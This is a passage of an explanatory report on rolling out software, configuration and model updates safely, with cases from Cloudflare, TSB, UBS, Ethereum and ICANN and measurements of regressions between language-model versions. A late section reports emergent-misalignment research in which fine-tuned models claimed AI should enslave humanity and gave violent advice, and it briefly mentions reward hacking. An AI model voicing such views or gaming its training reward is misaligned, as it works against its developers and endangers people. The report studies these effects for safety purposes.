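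If there is no usable earlier file, the operator must decide whether the system should fail open (let requests through without the check) or fail closed (refuse them). Failing open suits a bot score, which only refines a website's defences, but failing closed is better for a check that protects private records.

Customers can also choose their own timing. A hospital might take routine threat data an hour after everyone else but accept emergency protection immediately. This allows for differences in risk that a single schedule ignores, but customers who wait depend on others to go first. If everyone waited an hour, a faulty update would still reach everyone, only an hour later, so the operator still needs a canary group that agrees to receive changes early.

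### Cloudflare's programme in 2026

On 19 December 2025, Cloudflare announced a programme called Code Orange: Fail Small. Its main aim was to release configuration changes through the same staged process as software, in which each team defines the signs of success and failure, the rollout plan and the steps to take if something goes wrong. An automated system monitors each stage and reverses the change if a stage fails. Cloudflare planned to cover all its production systems by the end of March 2026.

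Before the programme was finished, one of its changes caused another outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, to Cloudflare's network. Staff removed unwanted prefixes by hand, and the programme was automating such work. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that a new cleanup task was supposed to request a list of prefixes awaiting deletion. It sent the request with an empty value, which the server treated as a request for all prefixes. The task then began deleting them.

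By the time an engineer stopped the task 50 minutes later, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes. Tuber and Trumic say the outage affected only some of these customers because the change reached them gradually. Nothing checked the results between deletions, though, so this was not a staged rollout. At the same pace, the task would have withdrawn every prefix in about three and a quarter hours. Cloudflare promised a circuit breaker that halts changes made too quickly or too widely.

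Recovery was slow because some customers had lost only their routes, while others had also lost the settings that connected their addresses to Cloudflare's services. Cloudflare was building a way to quickly return customers to a saved working state, but was not yet using it. According to the timeline, engineers restored the last prefixes five hours and seven minutes after the withdrawals began, although the post's introduction gives six hours and seven minutes.

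Cloudflare finished the programme in spring 2026, slightly later than planned. It describes a new tool, Snapstone, that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually and reverses it automatically if monitoring shows a problem. Snapstone can handle a data file like the one in November or a switch like the one in December. Systems now keep the old configuration if they can't read the new one. Some services also run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and free customers usually receive changes first.

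The programme also created backup access for 18 important services. In both 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed, much as the Rogers outage locked engineers out of the routers. More than 200 employees practised using the backup access on 7 April.

Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both 2025 outages, and that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible because both faults caused immediate errors that automatic monitoring could detect. Cloudflare also says its internal configuration changes no longer go out instantly "in most cases", but doesn't say how many still do.

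### When sending to everyone is justified

These precautions delay protection, and some customers may be attacked while they wait. In the worked comparison, when the hourly chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, a 30-minute rollout leads to an average of 2.5 successful attacks that an immediate release would have prevented. In that situation, the operator should send the update to everyone at once.

Such cases seem uncommon. Cloudflare has strong reasons to value speed, yet it concluded that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary", and it chose to stage its protection against the React flaw. The operator can reduce the harm from waiting by starting with the customers at greatest risk. For a flaw in React, a small group of React users could test the update first, and the rest could follow within minutes. Customers who don't use React lose little by waiting longer.

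When an update does have to go to everyone, these conditions make it safer:

1. The update uses only kinds of rules and values that every version of the program now running has already handled in live use.
2. Machines that can't read the new data keep using the old data.
3. Someone is watching the results and can reverse the update, even if it breaks the network or the login system.

The first condition matters most for updates that look trivial. Adding an address to a blocklist that changes every hour probably meets it. CrowdStrike's comparison with a 21st input did not meet it.

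An operator may need an emergency switch to turn off a harmful feature everywhere at once, as Google did in June 2025. Staging the change gains little if the service is already failing worldwide. But using the switch can run untested code. Cloudflare listed more global kill switches among its remedies after the November outage, and 17 days later, using an existing one caused the December outage. Engineers should therefore test each switch on every kind of feature it can turn off. If nothing is failing, as with Cloudflare's testing tool, they can turn the feature off in stages.

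## Preparing and running a single-event migration

If everyone has to move at one time, no small first group will run into the faults before the rest. The engineers have to find the faults beforehand, in rehearsals, and prepare for the ones they miss. Suppose the online service with a million daily sessions has to move all its customer records to a new database in one night. Its engineers could prepare like this:

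1. Write out the night step by step. Each step needs an owner, an expected duration and a check that shows it worked.
2. Rehearse on a copy of the live system, with the same configuration and the same amount of data. The test traffic should exceed the busiest normal hour, because worried customers log in more often than usual.
3. Freeze other changes from the last full rehearsal until the new system is stable. Otherwise the engineers will be migrating a system that they haven't rehearsed. If an urgent security fix has to go in, they should repeat the tests it could affect.
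4. Write down the go/no-go criteria, which are the results that must hold for the event to proceed, and name the person who decides. This has to happen before the results arrive.
5. Mark the point of no return in the plan, with the latest time at which the team can still turn back.
6. Prepare a fallback for each side of that point. Before it, the fallback is the old system. After it, the team needs another way to serve customers during repairs, such as a page that shows balances but accepts no payments.
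7. Staff the recovery. Suppliers' engineers should be on hand, and the help desk needs enough people for a bad day.

The engineers also have to rehearse the return to the old system, because the time it takes determines how late they can decide to go back. Suppose the service can close from 22:00 to 06:00. Copying the records takes three hours and checking them takes one, so the engineers should know by 02:00 whether the new database works. If going back takes two and a half hours, they have until 03:30 to decide, which leaves 90 minutes for repairs. If a rehearsal shows that going back takes four hours, they have to decide by 02:00, and after any delay in the copying they couldn't finish the checks and still reopen on time with the old database.

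Once the service reopens, switching back to the old database would lose new payments unless the engineers had also been copying them there, as in a blue-green deployment.

### Why TSB moved its customers together

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting its computer systems from Lloyds. In April 2018, TSB moved to a new platform over one weekend, and many customers lost access to their accounts.

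TSB could have stayed on Lloyds's systems until 2024, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that fined the bank. In December 2014, an outside assessment recommended leaving by copying those systems for another company to run, and TSB's board agreed. Then, in March 2015, the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB. Sabadell expected to save about £160 million a year by moving TSB to its own platform, Proteo. It had already moved seven banks to Proteo, usually by transferring all the data in a single weekend.

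TSB's migration was harder than earlier bank migrations, including Sabadell's in Spain, which had either moved data to a platform already in use or created a platform without materially changing what it did. TSB needed a heavily adapted version of Proteo, running in new data centres, and would move its customers there at nearly the same time. It therefore combined an unproven platform with a data migration and exposed every customer to both at once.

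TSB chose what the regulator calls a "predominantly single event" partly because moving in stages between platforms run by two different companies would have been difficult and expensive, and TSB believed that Lloyds was resistant to it. TSB also thought a single event would disturb customers least. If it had moved one product at a time, customers whose current account had moved before their mortgage could not have seen both together. Moving one sort code (the number that identifies a branch) at a time had the same drawback. Staging by customer might have avoided most of this, although people with joint accounts would have had to move together.

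Starting in 2017, TSB moved some functions early: its ATMs, its mobile app and its connection to Faster Payments, the UK's system for quick bank transfers. It later described the whole migration as "carried out in stages". That was true of the functions, but most of the customer data moved in one weekend.

Some of these early moves led to outages, and recovery sometimes took longer than the service agreements allowed. These problems were useful warnings, but TSB treated them as expected, temporary setbacks and assumed that the platform would mature before the main migration. The managers of Canada's Phoenix pay system also went ahead after early problems.

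### Planning backwards from a date

By October 2015, TSB was working towards a migration in November 2017. Its planners started from the deadline and fitted the work into the time before it, which they called planning "right-to-left". They knew this was "aspirational" and later made a left-to-right plan, which starts with the work and estimates when it will finish. An outside firm reviewed that plan and found that it covered the major activities, but the target date stayed the same.

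The programme ran late from the start. On 20 September 2017, TSB decided it had to replan, and nine days later it told the public that the migration would take place in the first quarter of 2018. Its board did not approve the new plan until 24 October, so the bank had announced a date almost a month before it finished working out how long the remaining work would take.

The new plan put more emphasis on testing, but the programme soon fell behind the new schedule too. To keep to it, the team departed from some of its own testing principles. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that TSB had not assessed how these departures affected the overall risk. It also acknowledged that TSB had always intended to wait until it was ready. This intention gave little protection because the bank's measure of readiness weakened as the date approached.

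### Load tests at one of two data centres

The new platform had two data centres that would serve customers at the same time, so that one could keep running if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under load, but in the weeks before the migration its IT department accepted a proposal from SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that built the platform, to test only one.

Testing both had risks, because it would have meant running load tests in the live environment, but TSB did not weigh them against the risk of skipping the test. Its IT staff regarded the decision as purely technical and made it informally, without documenting it or referring it to the committee responsible for testing. The final test report noted the omission for the digital services, but a summary for decision-makers did not explicitly mention it.

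That final report arrived on the afternoon of 17 April 2018, the day before the board met to consider going ahead. The board's main document for the decision was 972 pages long. It included assurances from SABIS and its suppliers, but some of these assurances described work they still expected to finish.

TSB gave up its ability to turn back in two steps. On 10 April, the board approved a formal notice to Lloyds giving up TSB's option to take a copy of the old platform. This committed the bank to the new platform a week before the load tests ended. TSB could still delay the migration weekend, and the board and a sub-committee took further decisions up to 22 April. Once the data had moved, going back was essentially impossible because Lloyds's platform would be disabled very soon afterwards.

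### The migration and its cost

The data transfer worked. TSB (2019) says that every account moved "to the penny", after nine successful dress rehearsals and transition events and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. But customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and the problems reached all 550 branches. Inconsistent settings in the two data centres made sessions on the app and website fail, and customers who couldn't log in then overwhelmed the branches and call centres. TSB significantly improved some of the digital services within three days, but some problems lasted for months.

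The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB £18.9 million, reduced from £27 million because the bank settled early. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how banks treat their customers, fined TSB another £29.75 million. The bank also paid customers £32.7 million in redress. It put its post-migration costs for 2018 at about £330 million, roughly equal to two years of the savings Sabadell had hoped for.

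TSB's board commissioned a review from the law firm Slaughter and May and published it in full in November 2019. The review criticised the oversight of suppliers and TSB's testing of the platform. The board disagreed with parts of it. TSB argued that a key cause was the inconsistent set-up of two data centres that were supposed to be identical, and that the evidence before the board had indicated that TSB was ready to migrate. The chairman, Richard Meddings, said the review "doesn't paint the full picture".

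The board has a point, since nobody had clearly told it about the missing test. But its explanation and the criticism of the testing can both be right. The settings caused failures, and a load test of both data centres might have found some of the errors before customers did. The board relied on reports of readiness without learning how far the tests differed from the plan.

### What moving in waves would have changed

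Some of the damage came from moving everyone together, and some would have occurred anyway. The table gives a judgement on each part.

| Problem at TSB | Likely effect of moving customers in waves |
|---|---|
| **Inconsistent data centres** | The first wave might have revealed the fault, but the employee pilot had not |
| **Overloaded branches and call centres** | Far fewer customers would have needed help at once |
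| **No return to Lloyds's platform** | Customers still waiting could have stayed there, but those who had moved might still have had no way back |
| **Missing load test** | The gap would have remained, and early waves might have been too small to expose it |
| **Slow response by suppliers** | Staff could have practised on a smaller incident, if TSB had acted on what it learned |

If one customer in ten had needed help, moving everyone at once would have produced 520,000 calls or visits, while a first wave of 5% would have produced 26,000. The single event therefore made the failure much larger, but it did not cause the configuration errors or lead anyone to drop the test.

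### UBS's waves of Credit Suisse clients

UBS took over its failing Swiss rival Credit Suisse in 2023 and moved that bank's clients to its own systems in groups. The two banks' Swiss units first had to merge legally, which they did on 1 July 2024, according to UBS. The transfers in Switzerland began in 2025. UBS (2026) announced on 18 March 2026 that it had finished moving about 1.2 million clients worldwide.

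Private Banker International reported that UBS had postponed the transfer of a group of ultra-rich clients from September 2025 to January 2026, with further waves planned for February and March. The delay raised doubts about the end-of-March target, but UBS said that the migration was going as planned, and it met the target. A bank that moves clients in waves can delay one group without delaying the others, which TSB could not do in its main migration event.

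Migrating in waves still required a great deal of preparation. FStech's *UBS completes major Credit Suisse client migration milestone* describes the Swiss transfer as a ten-month effort, with more than 80,000 tests and 132,000 hours of staff training. Swissinfo reported that UBS also added capacity in its branches and support teams. Because clients moved over many months, the bank had to keep the old Credit Suisse systems running and could begin the final phase of shutting them down only after the last clients had moved.

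UBS says the process went smoothly for clients, but no regulator has investigated that claim in the way two regulators examined TSB. Comparing the two banks also isn't a fair test of migrating in waves, because UBS had three advantages that TSB lacked. It had less than a quarter as many clients to move, the systems they were moving to already served its own clients, and it owned both sets of systems, so clients could wait on the old one without another company's agreement. A bank that rents its old platform would need to negotiate a long enough overlap in the contract before it could copy UBS's approach.

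### Ethereum's Merge and its rehearsals

Unlike UBS, which could choose which clients to move first, Ethereum's developers have to change the blockchain's rules for everyone at once. If some computers accept a transaction that others reject, the ledger splits into two versions with different records of who owns what. Operators therefore install the software in advance and activate it at the same time, as they did for the Fusaka upgrade.

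The largest of these switches was the Merge of 15 September 2022. Until then, computers called miners had competed to add new blocks of transactions by doing huge amounts of calculation. The Merge replaced miners with validators, who deposit some of Ethereum's currency and can lose part of it if they break the rules. The validators' system had been running alongside the main ledger since December 2020 without processing users' transactions, so the developers had almost two years of experience with it before anyone's payments depended on it.

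Ethereum's developers rehearsed the Merge on public test networks, whose currency has no value, so that operators could practise with the same software they would use later. Three existing test networks went through the Merge in 2022: Ropsten in June, Sepolia in July and Goerli in August.

The developers also ran shadow forks, in which they configured a small number of computers to start from the live ledger and switch to the new rules early. The rest of the network continued under the old rules, while the small group kept receiving copies of real users' transactions. This tested the software with the full size and variety of the live data, which a test network lacks. The first shadow fork of the main network took place in April 2022, and more than ten followed or were under way by September.

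The developers even split the activation into two steps. On 6 September, an upgrade called Bellatrix prepared the validators' software. The Merge followed nine days later, when the total mining work reached a preset figure. The network kept running throughout.

### Pectra's failures on the test networks

By September 2024, the bundle of changes called Pectra had grown so large that the developers split it in two. The first part kept the name, and the second became the basis of Fusaka. The second part included PeerDAS, which lets each computer check a sample of the data instead of downloading all of it.

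Pectra still failed on two test networks. On Holesky, on 24 February 2025, three of the main programs that operators use had the wrong address for the contract that receives validators' deposits. Computers running those programs accepted a block that the others correctly rejected. Most validators used one of the three programs and so followed the wrong version of the ledger. They couldn't simply switch to the correct version, because Ethereum penalises validators for contradictory votes. The network took about two weeks to start finalising transactions again.

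The second failure happened on Sepolia on 5 March. That network uses an unusual deposit contract, which produced a kind of record the software wasn't written to handle. Validators produced empty blocks until the developers distributed a fix.

Both faults depended on settings particular to the test networks, so neither would have occurred in the same form on the main one. Conversely, a fault in the main network's own settings might not show on any test network. Shadow forks help reveal such faults because they start from the live ledger. Ethereum relies on several independent programs so that a bug in one won't stop the network, but in the Holesky failure three of them had the same mistake.

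The developers took these failures seriously. They launched a new test network, Hoodi, in March 2025 and activated Pectra there on 26 March. Pectra went live on the main network six weeks later, on 7 May, without a similar failure. The delay was a minor problem compared with a split in the live ledger, where returning to the old rules would require thousands of independent operators to agree on which transactions to undo.

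### Replacing the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Resolvers, which internet providers usually run, look up these addresses for their users. Many resolvers also check digital signatures to make sure nobody has forged the answers, and these checks ultimately depend on one key at the top of the system, the root key. If a resolver that checks signatures doesn't have the current root key, its checks fail and its users can't reach websites.

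ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, replaces the key in stages but activates the new one on a single date. It first publishes the new key beside the old one. Most resolvers automatically add the new key to their trusted list after seeing it with a valid signature for 30 days. ICANN later begins signing with only the new key.

The first replacement was due on 11 October 2017, but ICANN (2017) postponed it about two weeks before because new data suggested that a significant number of resolvers were not ready. According to *Root KSK roll delayed* (2017), a message to network operators, about 5% of the roughly 12,000 addresses that reported their trusted keys that September had only the old key.

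Nobody knew how many people this would affect. SIDN's *Root KSK rollover postponed* put the number of people using resolvers that check signatures at about 750 million, but a resolver may serve anything from a single household to a whole country. The reports were also unreliable. Wessels and Arends (2026) recall in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that some resolvers listed keys the root had never used, while others gave contradictory answers, possibly because several machines shared an address.

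SIDN pointed out that the plan had always included the option of backing out. However, there was no agreed limit on how much harm was acceptable, and ICANN afterwards asked the internet community for objective measures of harm and acceptable values for them. ICANN and its partner Verisign also used the delay to contact software developers and operators who had not added the new key.

The change took place on 11 October 2018 with little disruption. APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) quotes ICANN as knowing of only two internet providers that had outages around that time, possibly from another cause. It is hard to tell from this whether the postponement was necessary. The year of extra work may have prevented a serious outage, or the danger may always have been smaller than the 5% figure suggested.

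### The second key change, in October 2026

For the second replacement, ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025, 21 months before it would start using it. According to Wessels and Arends, more than 95% of reporting resolvers had the new key after about 500 days, much as in the first replacement. In 2017, ICANN had stopped the change because up to 5% of reporting resolvers lacked the new key. A similar share caused little trouble in 2018, so ICANN had better grounds for going ahead in 2026.

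The new key took over on 11 October 2026. Resolvers can store the old list of keys for up to two days, so failures could appear at different times. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption in the first days, only isolated problems. One administrator reported that mail servers running older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains and that emails were piling up. Another user found that his router's software had only the old key.

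On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Operators who don't know why their lookups fail may take longer than four days to report the failures, so the count of affected systems could still rise.

The old key stays on the trusted list until ICANN revokes it on 11 January 2027. Until then, ICANN could sign with it again if the new key caused serious trouble. The fallback options in SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), a presentation for network operators, include pausing the change and temporarily reversing it. The point of no return therefore comes three months after activation, whereas at TSB it came at almost the same time as the first evidence from customers.

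ICANN plans to change the signature type as well as the key in the next replacement. Some of the 12 responses to its proposal criticised the lack of defined criteria for adjusting the schedule. ICANN (2026) kept the plan but promised to publish criteria for moving from one phase to the next. The lack of a defined limit had complicated its first postponement more than eight years earlier.

### A go/no-go list for an outside reviewer

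A reviewer from outside the project can use these questions shortly before a single-event migration. Each "yes" needs a supporting measurement or document. If any answer is "no", the decision-maker should either postpone the event or accept that risk in writing and explain why waiting would be worse.

1. Did the team set its limits before it saw the results, and do the latest results meet all of them?
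2. Did the load test use the same arrangement of machines and settings that customers will use, with every data centre running? Ask for a comparison of the test and live configurations.
3. Has the team completed a full rehearsal within the time available, including the return to the old system?
4. Has the system stayed the same since that rehearsal? If not, which tests did the team repeat?
5. Does the decision-maker have a short list of every planned test that the team dropped, reduced or replaced, with the reason and the person who agreed to it?
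6. Has the team found the cause of each failure in the earlier stages and shown that its repair works?
7. Do the suppliers' assurances describe finished work, and has someone checked a sample of it?
8. Will all the important test results arrive before the point of no return? Check the contracts as well as the technical plan, because a notice to a supplier can remove the fallback before any data moves.
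9. If a tenth of all users needed help on the first day, could the staff cope? Use a higher share if users can't easily wait.
10. Have the operators and their suppliers practised recovering from several failures at once, without the network and login systems they normally use?
11. Is there a later date on which the event could take place, and can the decision-maker choose it without asking anyone whose bonus or contract depends on the original one?

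## How an update changes a learned system

The updates in earlier sections mostly changed written instructions, which an engineer can read and compare with the old ones. A learned system, such as a language model, instead calculates its answers from billions of numbers called weights, which its developers set by training. An engineer who compares the old and new weights number by number learns almost nothing about which answers will change.

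### What engineers can update

Suppose the online service uses a language model to answer customers' questions. Its engineers, or the company that supplies the model, could update any of these parts.

| Part | What it does | How a change reaches users |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Determine how the model turns a question into an answer | Directly, when new weights replace the old |
| **Training data** | Gives the model examples to learn from | Only through new weights |
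| **Reward signals** | Score answers during training, so that the model gives more of the high-scoring kind | Only through new weights |
| **System prompt** | Gives the model standing instructions before each question | Directly, with the same weights |
| **Tools** | Let the model use other programs, such as an order search | Directly, with the same weights |
| **Serving software** | Runs the model and carries questions and answers | Directly, with the same weights |

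A developer can change the training data or the reward signals separately, but either change requires more training. If the developer changes both before training, users receive the combined effect in one set of weights. The developer can change the system prompt, tools and serving software at any time without training.

The parts of a learned system depend on each other. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a prompt as a behavioural specification that a new model may interpret differently, for example by following some instructions more strictly. A customer's question may also pass through several uses of the model, such as a safety check, a search and a final formatting step, and engineers have to retest each one when the model changes.

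A company that rents a model over the internet may not know when the provider changes it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that a provider can alter the weights, safety policies or serving software while customers keep using the same address. The paper cites three bugs that Anthropic reported in 2025 in the service running Claude Sonnet 4. Customers' connection to the model had not changed, but routing errors affected up to 16% of requests and another bug put stray characters into answers.

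### Three differences from ordinary code

Engineers have no full specification to test a language model against. They can state that a payment program must charge $44 for a $40 order with 10% tax, but nobody can list the correct response to everything a customer might type to a language model, so tests cover only a sample of possible inputs. The model can also answer the same question differently on different runs.

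A language model uses many of the same weights to answer customers' questions about refunds and passwords, so training it on refund questions can also change its answers about passwords. In ordinary software, the code for refunds and the code for passwords can be in separate files, and an engineer who edits one can check that the other is unchanged.

Finally, a faulty answer is often fluent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives three examples from an upgrade of Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download. In one, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new version named the howler monkey. In another, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students paying $15. The old version correctly gave the week's total as $7,425. The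 new version gave $2,925, which is the total if the week has only one weekday.

In the third example, the task was to write a program that counts collisions when *n* cars drive each way and every car meets every oncoming car. The old version's program returned *n* × *n*, and the new version's returned *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For ten cars each way, the new program reports 45 collisions when there are 100. It runs without an error, so only a test that contains the right answer would catch the fault. Ordinary software can also fail silently, as when Cloudflare's older routing software gave every request a bot score of zero, but language models commonly fail this way.

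### Counting the answers that change

Say the engineers test both versions of their model on 1,000 questions with known answers. The old model gets 800 right and the new one gets 850.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| **Old model wrong** | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The 60 questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong are negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all questions, here 6%. Churn is the share of questions whose outcome changed in either direction, here (60 + 110)/1,000, or 17%.

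Papers use different denominators for this rate, so anyone comparing two published rates has to check which one each paper uses. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, divide by all the questions, as above, while Sheng and Lu divide by those the old model got right, which gives 60/800, or 7.5%.

Average accuracy rose by five percentage points, but that figure depends only on the difference between the 110 improvements and the 60 negative flips. The same rise could come from 50 improvements and no negative flips, or from 200 improvements and 150 negative flips. The average also doesn't show which users get worse results. Suppose 100 of the questions are about refunds, and 40 of the negative flips are among them. If the old model answered 90 of those 100 questions correctly and the new one fixed none of the other 10, accuracy on refunds fell from 90% to 50% even though the overall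 average rose.

Churn in right and wrong answers also misses some changes. The new model may give different wrong answers to the 90 questions that both models got wrong, and Echterhoff and colleagues argue that this matters because users learn to work around familiar mistakes. *RADE* (2026) instead measures churn in the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. This measure would show whether a new model had started to approve refunds that the old one sent to staff. It would not show a right answer turning into a wrong one, because both versions answered, so engineers need to score correctness separately.

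These measures predate today's chatbots. According to Echterhoff and colleagues, researchers in 2020 were already measuring the share of an old model's correct answers that a new one keeps (740/800, or 92.5%, in the example), and the negative flip rate followed in 2021 for models that sort items into categories. In an early study of a commercial chatbot, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Cacioli (2026) recounts in *Beyond the Mean* that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Chishti and colleagues add that the share of its code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. The code itself may not have become worse, since extra text around a program can stop it running.

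### Measured changes between recent versions

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in July and August 2026. They used 900 public test questions: 500 on graduate-level knowledge, 100 on olympiad mathematics and 300 on following exact instructions. They asked each model every question 50 times, changing only the model name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points, or ten of the 50 runs, and the change was too large to be explained by chance.

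| Upgrade and test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5.4 to 5.5, knowledge** | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| **5.4 to 5.5, mathematics** | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| **5.4 to 5.5, instructions** | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| **5.5 to 5.6 Sol, knowledge** | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| **5.5 to 5.6 Sol, mathematics** | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
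| **5.5 to 5.6 Sol, instructions** | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every comparison showed both gains and losses, including the direct upgrade from 5.4 to 5.6 Sol. Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, the same method found almost no reliable changes.

On following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict grading, but only 0.04 points lower when graders ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might never notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often.

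These rates probably overstate what an ordinary user would see. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and screened out several well-known tests, because a question that every model always gets right reveals little. They also studied only one company's models.

#### One run is not enough

A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time will sometimes appear to have changed when it hasn't. Across Xu and Wu's nine comparisons, performance became reliably worse on 202 questions. When they compared one randomly chosen run of each model, the answer went from right to wrong on only 87 of those questions, and from wrong to right on ten.

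Cacioli found much the same with smaller models. He compared two versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, and two versions of Qwen, asking each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. For Llama, he also ran a single test with the randomness switched off. That test missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions on which the model had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged were not reliable.

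Qwen became reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and worse on 12.7%, while its average rose by 2.8 points. However, random relabelling could have produced as many declines, so the evidence for them is weak. The paper's counts for Llama are inconsistent, giving the share of changed questions as either 21% or 30%. Both families improved in three of the four subjects tested, but Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law.

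#### The same upgrade, better and worse

Whether an upgrade helps can depend on the prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade from 0 to 3 how well passages answer search queries, and compared the grades with people's. With the prompts unchanged, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini had opposite effects on one of their two sets of queries. Exact agreement fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under a short prompt, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under a prompt that had the model grade each passage against a list of questions.

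Under the short prompt, 28.0% of judgements in that upgrade went from right to wrong. The paper describes this as a share of the old model's correct judgements, but the 20-point fall in agreement is possible only if the figure is a share of all judgements. The figure can be much lower for smaller upgrades. It was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, two versions of a Google model from 2026.

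Going back to the old model causes negative flips too. Under the short prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of judgements from right to wrong, but moving back would have done the same to 21.8%. In the example of 1,000 questions, a rollback would restore 60 correct answers and lose 110. Users who relied on those 110 would see the rollback as a fault.

The largest losses appear in Sheng and Lu's tests of downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Updating Mistral's model from version 0.2 to 0.3 raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems by 1.8 points, but the new version failed on 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved, or 55%. On easier school mathematics, Qwen3 failed on only 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved, or 2.6%. The old Mistral model solved few of the harder problems, and some of those successes may have been lucky,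 which would make them easy to lose.

### Narrow training with broad effects

All these upgrades changed many things at once, so they can't show how far the effects of one narrow change can spread. An experiment on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, provides some evidence. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. They call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions or people's interests.

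The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026). On a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned version gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said, for example, that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. The researchers chose these questions, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

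In a control experiment, the effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had deliberately asked for insecure code, according to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File*. The broad effect therefore depended on the model giving flawed code to people who hadn't asked for it. Testing the finished models' code would not distinguish the two cases, since both models learned to write insecure code.

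Other researchers have since produced the effect with different data and models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial data, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work that traced the effect in a smaller Qwen model to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Adding that direction to a normal model caused as many as 50% of its answers to be misaligned, and removing it from the affected model stopped the misalignment.

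The cause is still uncertain. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training erodes the good behaviour instilled by earlier training, whereas Nature Asia reports that the original researchers suggest rewarding bad behaviour in one task reinforces it in others. Betley and colleagues say that much is unresolved and call for a science that can predict when an intervention will have this result. The measurements are also in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that divides the effect into parts, cites a paper arguing that such research needs stronger evidence.

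The training examples in these experiments were harmful, so the results don't show that every small update has this effect. Fine-tuning a model on good answers about refunds is quite different. The more realistic danger is that harmful examples get into the training data by accident. The survey lists experiments that began with unintended contamination of that data, and others that began with reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

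#### Evidence that changes stay local

Many fine-tuning changes appear limited. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) summarises research that found fine-tuning mostly adjusts mechanisms the model already has, mainly changes the later stages of its computation, and leaves the weights close to their old values. Large upgrades also leave many answers unchanged. In Xu and Wu's comparisons, between 54% and 80% of questions showed no practical change, even though they had chosen tests where change was likely.

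But a small change inside a model can still affect its behavior broadly. The study that found the single direction in Qwen produced misalignment by adding only nine of the smallest possible adapters, which are sets of extra weights that leave the original ones unchanged. After fine-tuning a model on refund questions, the engineers should therefore also test it on unrelated subjects, including requests it ought to refuse.

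### Training the new model to keep old answers

A developer can reduce negative flips during training by using the old model as a teacher. Echterhoff and colleagues studied companies that take a general model and train an adapter for each task, such as summarising conversations. When the general model changes, the company has to train the adapter again. Their method then trains a compatibility adapter in these steps:

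1. Start with a copy of the new task adapter.
2. Go through the task's training examples and have the model predict each next token.
3. If the prediction is right, adjust the adapter towards the new model's probabilities.
4. If it is wrong, adjust the adapter towards the old model's probabilities.

This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an upgrade from Llama 1 to Llama 2. A 40% cut would reduce the 60 negative flips in the earlier example to 36.

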